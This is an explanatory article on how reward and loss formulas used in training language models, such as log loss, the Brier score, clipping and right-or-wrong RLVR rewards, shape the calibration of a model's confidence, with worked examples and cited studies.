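# How reward bounds and clipping change calibration incentives when training models

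## Confidence, calibration and the rewards that train language models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. It is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Developers train these models in several stages, each of which scores the model's output with a different formula. Some formulas set no limit on the penalty for a confident error, while others cap that penalty or give a fixed reward for a right answer and nothing for anything else. The formula determines whether a model scores better by expressing its actual chance of being right or by overstating it.

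### Three signals of confidence

"The model's confidence" can mean three different things. One is the probability the model assigns to its own output. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y gives π(y), the probability that the model produces that answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Long answers get small products however good they are, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead, which is 0.88 here. Neither number is quite the same as the chance that the answer is right, because both describe one exact wording and a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same correct answer.

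Stated confidence is a number or phrase that a model uses to give its chance of being right, such as "I am 80% sure". Phrases can be scored only with a scale that maps them to probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten classes, from "No chance" for 0 to 10% up to "Almost certain" for 90 to 100%.

The remaining signal is the model's behaviour, which is whether it answers, hedges, or abstains by writing something like "I don't know". Abstention is a coarse signal because it shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below some threshold t. But people who use a model see only its text, so they rely on its stated confidence and behaviour, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

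Training can change one of these signals without changing the others. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then measured how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a random right answer carries more confidence than a random wrong one. The token probabilities of the answers scored 0.72, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.50, which is no better than chance.

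In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues had the model write its answer first, froze that answer, and applied the reward only to the confidence number that followed. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compared a model's internals before and after calibration training. The results suggest that the pretrained model already contained the relevant signal, and that training mostly changed how the late layers turned it into words.

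The token probabilities a model assigns to an answer also depend on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four datasets and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Researchers who claim that training raised or lowered a model's confidence therefore need to specify which signal they measured and, for token probabilities, what text came before the answer.

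### Measuring calibration

Let p be the actual chance that an answer is right and q the confidence the model states. A model is overconfident when its average q is higher than the fraction of its answers that are right, and underconfident when it is lower. Calibration is a property of many answers together and is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

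The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort answers into bins of similar confidence, take the size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 70 are right. There is only one bin, so the ECE is its gap, 0.20. If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 65 are right, the second bin has a gap of 0.05 in the other direction, and the ECE over all 200 answers is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.125.

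ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so a reader can't tell from 0.125 alone that this model is overconfident on balance (its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy 67.5%). A model that gave 67.5% confidence for all 200 answers would get a perfect ECE of 0, but its confidence would not help the user tell which answers were more likely to be right. ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins.

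ECE is still informative alongside other figures. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with the 1-or-0 reward had an accuracy of 63%, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same ECE and AUROC by stating 100% every time. The gap in ECE between stated confidence and token probabilities can also vary with the language of the question. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 on multiple-choice questions in African languages, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal.

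### Scoring rules

ECE is computed over a batch of answers, but training needs a reward for each answer. The theory for such rewards comes from weather forecasting. A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster based on the stated probability and the outcome. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A model that states 90% and is wrong gets 0.9² = 0.81. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same error gets −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Both are penalties, so lower is better. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, while log loss grows without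 limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%.

A scoring rule is proper when the forecaster's expected payment is highest for reporting its true belief. It is strictly proper when every other report earns less, in the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. The expected penalty is

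p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. With p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 70% and 0.25 for a report of 90%. For log loss, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is also zero only at q = p.

Some authors write scores as penalties to minimise, and others as rewards to maximise. Flipping the sign to convert one into the other does not change which report has the best expected score. The same is true of multiplying the score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that does not depend on the report. Bani-Harouni and colleagues, for instance, rescale their logarithmic reward to run from −1 to 1.

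### What each stage of training pays for

In pretraining, a network reads a very large body of text and predicts each next token from the tokens before it. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out, training raises the sum of log P(next token | earlier tokens), which is log loss with the sign reversed. The loss is 0.69 when the network gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 when it gives that token 0.01. Pretraining therefore rewards the network for putting probability on whatever the text contains, even where the text repeats a mistake. This produces a base model, which continues a text rather than answering a question.

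Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to follow instructions. People or other models write demonstrations of good responses, and training raises the log-likelihood of those responses token by token. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) writes the objective as the log-probability of an expert's reasoning and final answer together. The formula is the same as in pretraining, but it now rewards imitating the demonstrations. If the expert wrote "certainly", the model scores best by giving "certainly" a high probability, whether or not its own answers to such questions tend to be right.

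In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers instead of learning to copy supplied text, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, on the assumption that a difference d in score corresponds to a preference probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A lead of 2 points thus means that about 88% of comparisons should favour the higher-scoring answer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the last step, in which the language model maximises the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that the method was central to InstructGPT, a 2022 system whose answers people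 preferred to those of much larger base models. The reward model's score is a prediction of human approval and has no built-in range. Stated confidence affects the score only insofar as the reward model has learned to favour or penalise that confidence.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program or an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept a KL penalty and used about 30,000 prompts, which covered school and competition mathematics and instructions that a program can check. A correct response received 10 and any other response 0. Most later work uses 1 and 0, the right-or-wrong reward that Damani and colleagues used. Because the reward depends only on whether the checker accepts the final answer, a lucky guess gets as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same zero as an error. Any confidence the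 model states alongside its answer does not affect the reward, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls that confidence "unsupervised".

### Four things that go by the name of bounding or clipping

Some reward formulas have a limited range without any clipping. The right-or-wrong reward takes only two values, and the Brier score always lies between 0 and 1. The Brier penalty still increases with the size of the error, up to its maximum at full confidence in a wrong answer.

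A trainer can also clip the stated probability before scoring it. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues replace any confidence below a small ε with ε, and any confidence above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same in one of its rewards. If ε is 0.01, a claim of 100% gets the same reward as a claim of 99%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Clipping doesn't change the reward for claims between 1% and 99%.

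Clipping the score itself is a different operation, though it can look almost the same in code. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast news events. One comparison used a logarithmic score that treats any probability under 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001, so the score never falls below ln 0.001, about −6.9. Because this floor limits only the loss, a forecaster that moves from 99.9% to 100% still gains a little when right and loses nothing more when wrong. The floored score is therefore no longer exactly proper, as Ye and colleagues note. Their main experiments use the Brier score.

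The last kind of clip applies to the model's update rather than the reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares the probability of each token after an update with its probability before. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) says the clip "removes the incentive" for moving that ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. *Tulu 3* set ε to 0.2. At that setting, if a reinforced token starts at 10%, there is no further incentive to raise its probability past 12% in that round. But the next round starts from the new level, so the clip slows the change without limiting its total size, and ten such rounds could raise the probability to 62%.

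### Bounded and proper are separate properties

Whether a reward is bounded does not determine whether it favours honest reports. The table gives the average reward for stating four different levels of confidence in an answer that has probability p = 0.7 of being right, with penalties shown as negative rewards. The linear score in the third row gives q, the stated confidence, when the answer is right and 1 − q when it is wrong.

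| Reward | Bounded? | q = 50% | q = 70% | q = 90% | q = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss, sign reversed | no | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.76 | −∞ |
| Brier score, sign reversed | yes | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Linear score | yes | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Log loss and the Brier score both give the highest expected reward for reporting the honest 70%, although log loss is unbounded and the Brier score is bounded. The linear score is also bounded, and it gives more reward for confidence in right answers and less for confidence in wrong ones. However, it is improper because its expected reward is highest when the model reports 100%.

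The right-or-wrong reward for an answer is the same whatever confidence the model states, so an honest report scores no better or worse than any other. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, therefore count it as proper only in a weak sense. It is improper by the strict standard. The weak sense is of little use for training, because a reward that does not depend on the stated confidence cannot correct a bad report.

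Even the weak sense does not hold for token probabilities. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%. A model that produces them in those proportions earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a model that always produces the likelier one earns 0.70. These figures match the linear row because the right-or-wrong reward is the linear score for probabilities over answers. *SanSi* (2026) makes the same observation about its decision model, where such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability".

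Damani and colleagues compared the two kinds of bounded reward by training two copies of the same base model. The first copy received the right-or-wrong reward, and the second received that reward minus the Brier score of its stated confidence, a difference that always lies between −1 and 1. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 63.0% for the first copy and 62.1% for the second, but the ECE was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

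## Log loss in pretraining and the calibration it produces

Pretraining applies log loss to every token, so a base model's calibration depends on what that loss rewards. Because log loss has no upper limit, it penalizes overconfidence near certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does.

### Why the honest probability is optimal

When a model gives probability q to an event with chance p, the slope of its expected log loss simplifies to

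−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as q − p. The loss therefore falls as q rises towards p and grows once q passes it, so its only minimum is at q = p. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) confirms this with the second derivative, p/q² + (1 − p)/(1 − q)², which is positive everywhere.

The result for two outcomes also holds for next-token prediction, which has tens of thousands of possible outcomes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the average log loss into two parts. One part comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities qᵢ instead of the true ones pᵢ. Because ln x is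 never more than x − 1, Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) = 0. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the model gives every token its true probability.

### The cost of overstating near certainty

For an event with two outcomes, the extra log loss from stating q when the truth is p is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The extra Brier score is (q − p)². If the true chance is 99% and the model states 99.99%, the extra log loss is

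0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) = −0.010 + 0.046 = 0.036.

The table compares this with other misstatements.

| True chance | Stated | Extra log loss | Extra Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50.99% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 0.036 | 0.0001 |
| 99% | 99.9999% | 0.082 | 0.0001 |
| 99% | 100% | ∞ | 0.0001 |

The first three rows misstate the chance by 0.99 percentage points, and the Brier score penalizes them equally. Under log loss, overstating a 99% chance by this amount adds about 185 times as much expected loss as overstating a 50% chance, and about 12 times as much as understating a 99% chance. Almost all of the expected loss comes from the one case in a hundred where the event doesn't happen, when the loss is 9.21 instead of 4.61. Each further nine in the stated probability adds another 2.3 to the loss in that case.

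Log loss and the Brier score are both proper, so the absence of an upper bound on log loss changes only how heavily it penalizes a given departure from honest probabilities. A network has limited capacity, and training uses it where it lowers the loss most. We should therefore expect a network trained on log loss to devote far more capacity to distinguishing a 99% chance from a 99.99% chance than one trained on the Brier score. Log loss also rules out assigning a probability of exactly zero to any token in the text, since one such token would make the loss on the whole text infinite.

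### How well calibrated next-token probabilities are

Developers rarely publish calibration figures, so most of the evidence comes from open models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on recent releases from nine model families and found no calibration figures.

These models are very well calibrated on next tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 23 base models from the Pythia and Qwen families, with 14 million to 72 billion parameters, on web text collected in August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data. They compared the probability of each model's most likely next token with how often that token came next. Over roughly 90,000 predictions per model, the ECE was between 0.004 and 0.016. Within the Qwen2.5 family, ECE fell by 0.007 between the 0.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models and showed no clear change between 14 billion and 72 billion.

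That ECE covers only the most likely token, so they also looked for errors in the full set of probabilities. They fitted corrections that could use a model's prediction but not the text before it, then measured how much each correction lowered the log loss on other text. Across 45 models, the reduction was always below 0.34% of the loss. A more flexible correction might reveal more errors, so this shows only that the errors are hard to find.

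Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it ignored the context and always gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the text. Its log loss would still be high, because the KL divergence also includes the information in the context that the model doesn't use.

### From tokens to whole answers

Next-token calibration carries over most directly to questions that a single token can answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave multiple-choice questions to four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They listed lettered options in the prompt and used the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a broad collection of tasks. Calibration improved with model size and with worked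 examples in the prompt.

Calibration also depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", the models chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. When they asked instead whether a proposed answer was true or false, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Log loss penalizes errors most near those extremes, so a severe penalty in training does not guarantee calibration in every question format.

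Calibration is harder to assess on open-ended questions because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group matched the reference answer.

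The pretraining loss contains nothing about meaning, so it is not obvious why a model should be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it with a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Suppose we lower the probability of every wording in the largest group until the group holds 60%, and raise all the other answers in proportion. The average log loss then falls by

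0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 per question.

They prove that a model is calibrated over such groups exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. If pretraining achieves all the reductions in loss that are easy to learn, the model will therefore be calibrated.

To make such an adjustment, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. It therefore has to estimate which answer it will give before it starts writing, though it doesn't have to identify the correct one. If pretraining finds the easy reductions in loss, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. They may not be calibrated when they reason step by step first, because they then can't estimate their answer until they have worked it out. The assumption about pretraining has only partial theoretical support.

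Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four datasets of school mathematics, competition mathematics, trivia and difficult factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. For Qwen3-8B on the competition problems, a smoothed version of ECE was about 0.02 for short answers and 0.03 for full sentences, but 0.20 after step-by-step reasoning. The base models that reasoned were underconfident. On the school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the other answers.

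To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Calibration tended to be good where the add-on succeeded and poor where it failed. Calibration did not improve with the models' accuracy, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that it improved with model size on questions with lettered options.

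Calibration comes from a low log loss on new data, so a network that trains on log loss but overfits can still be poorly calibrated. Many image classifiers train on log loss, and some are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to when training stops. Developers of classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves, even while the log loss on new examples rises, whereas developers of language models watch that loss and stop before it rises.

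Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss and can have the same effect. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning, using seven benchmark tasks and questions about whether its own answers were correct. Its average ECE on those tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034. The log loss applied directly to the model's judgements of its own answers, which pretraining text rarely contains.

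### Where the calibration stops

A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still state its confidence poorly, because pretraining, like supervised fine-tuning, rewards it for reproducing other people's expressions of certainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured both kinds of confidence in six base models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.04 to 0.10 for the probabilities of the option letters, and 0.17 to 0.52 when the models saw each option separately and stated a percentage. Part of this gap may come from the format, because the probabilities of four letters cannot add up to more than 1, while a model can state 90% for all four options. But the ECE was only 0.02 to 0.19 when the same models saw each option separately and their confidence was measured by the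 probability of the token for "true" instead of a stated number.

Even when a model is trained directly on its own record of right and wrong answers, its calibration may not carry over to other kinds of tasks. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to their models that predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly, and trained it with log loss on trivia questions. Its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion, where they were mostly too low.

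Long texts cause a different problem. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the uncertainty of base models as they write with their log loss on human text. The two should be equal in a calibrated model. In tests of four model families on up to 1,024 tokens of encyclopedia articles, stories and code, the models' uncertainty rose above their log loss as the text grew longer, so they became underconfident. The fitted trend implies that making a model ten times larger reduces this error by only about 11% on prose, compared with about 50% on code.

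### Wrong labels and the case for a bound

The unlimited penalty becomes a problem when some labels are wrong. Suppose each of a model's answers has a 99.99% chance of being right, but the answer key mismarks 1% of them. If the model states 99.99%, its average log loss is 0.093, but stating 99% lowers it to 0.056. The same change barely affects the average Brier score, which falls from 0.0101 to 0.0100.

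*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) works out a more general case, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each recorded outcome is wrong with probability η. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an expected log loss of ½ + η. Clipping these forecasts to between t and 1 − t can lower the loss, and the best t is 2η/(1 + 2η). With 5% of outcomes wrong, the best range is 9% to 91%, which lowers the expected loss from 0.550 to 0.545. The gain is small because few questions in this example are close to certain. It would be larger in a dataset of mostly easy questions.

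When binary labels are flipped with probability η, log loss is still proper, but expected loss is lowest when the model reports the probability of the recorded label, η + (1 − 2η)p, instead of the true probability p. The Brier score is bounded and has the same optimum, so bounding the loss doesn't restore the incentive to report p. A bound does limit the loss from a single wrong label, and so how strongly a few wrong labels can influence training.

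Log loss can also be bounded. Clipping the stated probability at ε and 1 − ε keeps the loss from exceeding −ln ε, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* proves that honesty remains optimal whenever p lies within that range. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) mixes a small share α of a uniform distribution into the model's predictions, because its guarantee about performance on new text uses a bounded loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 1%, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits, or 15.4 in the natural-log units used here.

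Research on noisy labels has also produced losses that depart further from log loss. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings that bounded losses withstand wrong labels better than unbounded ones. One example is generalized cross-entropy, which *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) describes as a blend of log loss and a loss similar to mean absolute error. If the labelled class has probability q, the loss is (1 − qᵏ)/k. It approaches log loss as k approaches 0, and at k = 1 it is equivalent to the improper linear score. For values in between, setting the slope to zero for two classes gives

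q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1 − k)).

With k = 0.7, a model gets the best expected score by stating 94% confidence in a class that has a 70% chance of being right. This overconfidence comes from the shape of the loss, since the Brier score is also bounded and doesn't cause it.

*Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) compared losses of this kind in video recognition. With 20% of labels wrong, generalized cross-entropy gave the most accurate model, at 46.2%, but also the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.37 compared with 0.28 for log loss. Symmetric cross-entropy, also designed for noisy labels, had an ECE of 0.24, so resisting noise doesn't have to worsen calibration. These are averages over only three training runs, and ECE doesn't measure whether the models were overconfident.

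Generalized cross-entropy is less affected by wrong labels because labels that the network gives a low probability have little influence on training. At k = 0.7, a label with probability 0.001 has less than 1% of the influence it would have under log loss. Early in training, however, the network gives most correct labels a low probability too, so it learns slowly. The sign-language study found that such losses fail with large vocabularies, and a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

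## Right-or-wrong rewards and the push towards certainty

Log loss and the Brier score both penalise a model for putting too much probability on an answer. RLVR's right-or-wrong reward has no such penalty, so a model earns the most reward by putting all its probability on its most likely answer, no matter how often that answer is wrong.

### Why the best policy is all or nothing

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) describes a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose 60% of patients with this description have appendicitis and 40% have a kidney stone. Each patient has only one of the two conditions, but the model reads the same text for all of them, so it can only choose how to divide its probability between the two answers.

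Let p(y) be the chance that answer y is right. The model earns 1 when it produces y and y is right, so its expected reward is

Σ π(y) p(y),

summed over all the answers it could give. If a is the probability it gives to appendicitis, this comes to 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a. Each percentage point that moves from the kidney stone to appendicitis adds 0.002 to the expected reward, whether a is 10% or 98%. The best policy (the usual word for a model's probabilities over its outputs) is therefore a = 100%, which earns 0.60. A calibrated 60/40 split earns 0.52.

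Log loss on the same patients is −0.6 ln a − 0.4 ln(1 − a). It is lowest at a = 60%, where it equals 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at 99% and to infinity at 100%. Training on identical data therefore ends at 60/40 with log loss and at 100/0 with the right-or-wrong reward.

The same holds for any number of answers. The expected reward is linear in π. It is a weighted average of the chances p(y), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves that a policy reaches that maximum only if all its probability lies on the highest-scoring outputs. Several outputs can tie for the highest score. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that if several responses are certain to be right, every way of dividing the probability among them earns the full reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *Decoupling Reasoning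 and Confidence* when they conclude that an optimal policy always puts all its probability on a single response. In the example, "appendicitis" and "acute appendicitis" could share the probability in any proportion. The probability of each wording could then be low, but the model would still be 100% confident in the diagnosis.

Always naming the more likely diagnosis makes sense for someone who needs a single answer, because it is right 60% of the time instead of 52%. But if training teaches the model to do this, its probabilities no longer show that 40% of patients have something else. A model that keeps the 60/40 probabilities can be just as accurate by always giving its most likely answer. For future work, Xie and colleagues suggest that training keep the probabilities calibrated and that the developer favour high-reward answers only when generating text, for instance by adjusting the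 sampling temperature.

### How training approaches the extreme

The optimum says where training would end if it ran forever. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the path towards it in an idealised setting, where the model chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient. The path depends on each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. The log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

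π(i) × advantage(i) − π(j) × advantage(j).

Appendicitis has an advantage of 0.6 − (0.4 + 0.2a) = 0.2(1 − a), and the kidney stone has an advantage of −0.2a. The log-odds of appendicitis therefore grow at the rate 0.4a(1 − a), which is 0.096 at a = 60% and 0.004 at 99%. Growth slows near certainty but never reverses, so a real model's overconfidence depends partly on when its developer stops training.

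Because each advantage is multiplied by the answer's own probability, answers that are already common gain most. Suppose a model gives two correct wordings probabilities of 30% and 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 60%. Both wordings have an advantage of 0.6, which gives products of 0.18 and 0.06. The common wording therefore becomes even more likely relative to the rare one, although both earn the same reward. This effect weakens as wrong answers become less likely, because the advantages shrink towards zero. Sinha and colleagues tested the prediction on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The trained model put most of its probability on one region, even with an added bonus for exploring.

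Language models show the same tendency. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the data they had used for supervised fine-tuning, its average ECE fell only from 0.163 to 0.135, a much smaller drop than fine-tuning had achieved. They attributed even that drop to better accuracy, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the linear reward, because GRPO also rescales rewards within each group.

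### Stated confidence that no reward touches

The linear reward pushes answer probabilities in a definite direction. It does nothing of the kind to a confidence number that the model writes after its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a family of rewards that mix correctness with the Brier score:

αc + (1 − α)(1 − (q − c)²),

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slope of the expected reward in q is 2(1 − α)(p − q), so the reward pulls q towards p for any α below 1. The pull weakens as α grows. For a model that overstates its confidence by 20 percentage points, the slope is −0.20 at α = 0.5 and −0.04 at α = 0.9. At α = 1 only the right-or-wrong reward is left, and the slope is zero everywhere.

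One might still expect training to reinforce high numbers, since a confident statement that follows a right answer gains probability along with the answer. But every number that could follow the same answer has the same advantage. Write ∇ for the gradient, which gives the change in the network's weights that raises a quantity fastest. For a fixed answer y with advantage A, the average update to the confidence number is

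A Σ π(q | y) ∇ ln π(q | y) = A ∇ Σ π(q | y) = 0,

because the probabilities of all the possible numbers always add up to 1.

Stated confidence can still drift in either direction. Each update uses a limited sample, so some confidence numbers are reinforced by chance, and the same weights produce both the answer and the number, so training one also changes the other. The reward doesn't correct these changes as they accumulate, and we can't predict their direction from the reward alone. The argument also doesn't cover confident phrases in the reasoning before an answer, which can earn reward by affecting which answer the model gives.

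### Putting the logarithm back

If the right-or-wrong reward produces certainty because it lacks a logarithm, training could put one back. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this to help models learn hard problems. Let s be the probability that a sampled response to a given question is right. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average of s over the questions, whereas maximum likelihood, the principle behind pretraining, would raise the average of ln s. The logarithm expands into the series

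ln s = −(1 − s) − (1 − s)²/2 − (1 − s)³/3 − …

Since (1 − s)ᵏ is the chance that k independent tries all fail, the kth term rewards the model for pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries, with a weight of 1/k. The first term is s − 1, which is the ordinary objective apart from a constant. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood that counts only success on a single try.

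Right-or-wrong rewards and maximum likelihood weight questions differently. If the model solves a question with probability s, the expected reward is s, which has a slope of 1, and the log-likelihood is ln s, which has a slope of 1/s. Maximum likelihood therefore gives a weight of 100 to a question the model solves 1% of the time and about 1.1 to one it solves 90% of the time, while the right-or-wrong reward gives both a weight of 1.

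In practice the change is small. For each question the trainer draws N responses, of which K are right. The simplest ordinary method adds up the updates from the right responses and divides by N, while the new method divides by K. If 2 of 16 responses are right, each right one counts for 1/2 instead of 1/16. A question with no right response gives no update, so a finite sample can't recover the whole series. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that the average update matches the first N terms of the series exactly. Drawing more responses therefore changes the objective and also makes the estimate less noisy. On mathematical reasoning, models trained with the new method used repeated samples up to 20 times more efficiently than models trained with GRPO.

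Those gains are in solving problems. The logarithm's effect on calibration depends on the questions. On any single question, the two gradients point in the same direction, because the factor 1/s changes only the size of the step, and both objectives are highest at s = 1. If a model can tell all its training questions apart and learn each answer, maximum likelihood also makes it certain, and its certainty on those questions is justified.

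The two objectives have different optima when the model can't tell questions apart. For the patients above, s equals a for the 60% with appendicitis and 1 − a for the 40% with a kidney stone. The average of ln s is then 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln(1 − a), which is log loss with the sign reversed, so the optimum returns to 60/40. As a rises, correct answers for the kidney-stone patients become rarer and each count for more, until the two groups' effects on a balance.

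With a finite sample, the balance is only approximate. Setting the slope of the shortened series to zero gives the best policy for each number of terms:

| Terms kept | Appendicitis | Kidney stone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 64% | 36% |
| 8 | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| all (log loss) | 60% | 40% |

Shortening the series to N terms also caps the loss at 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is 3.38 for 16 terms. This cap distorts the incentive near certainty. When there are two candidate answers, the best policy gives zero probability to one whose chance of being correct is 1/(N + 1) or less, which is about 6% for 16 terms. Under full log loss, that policy would have an infinite expected loss.

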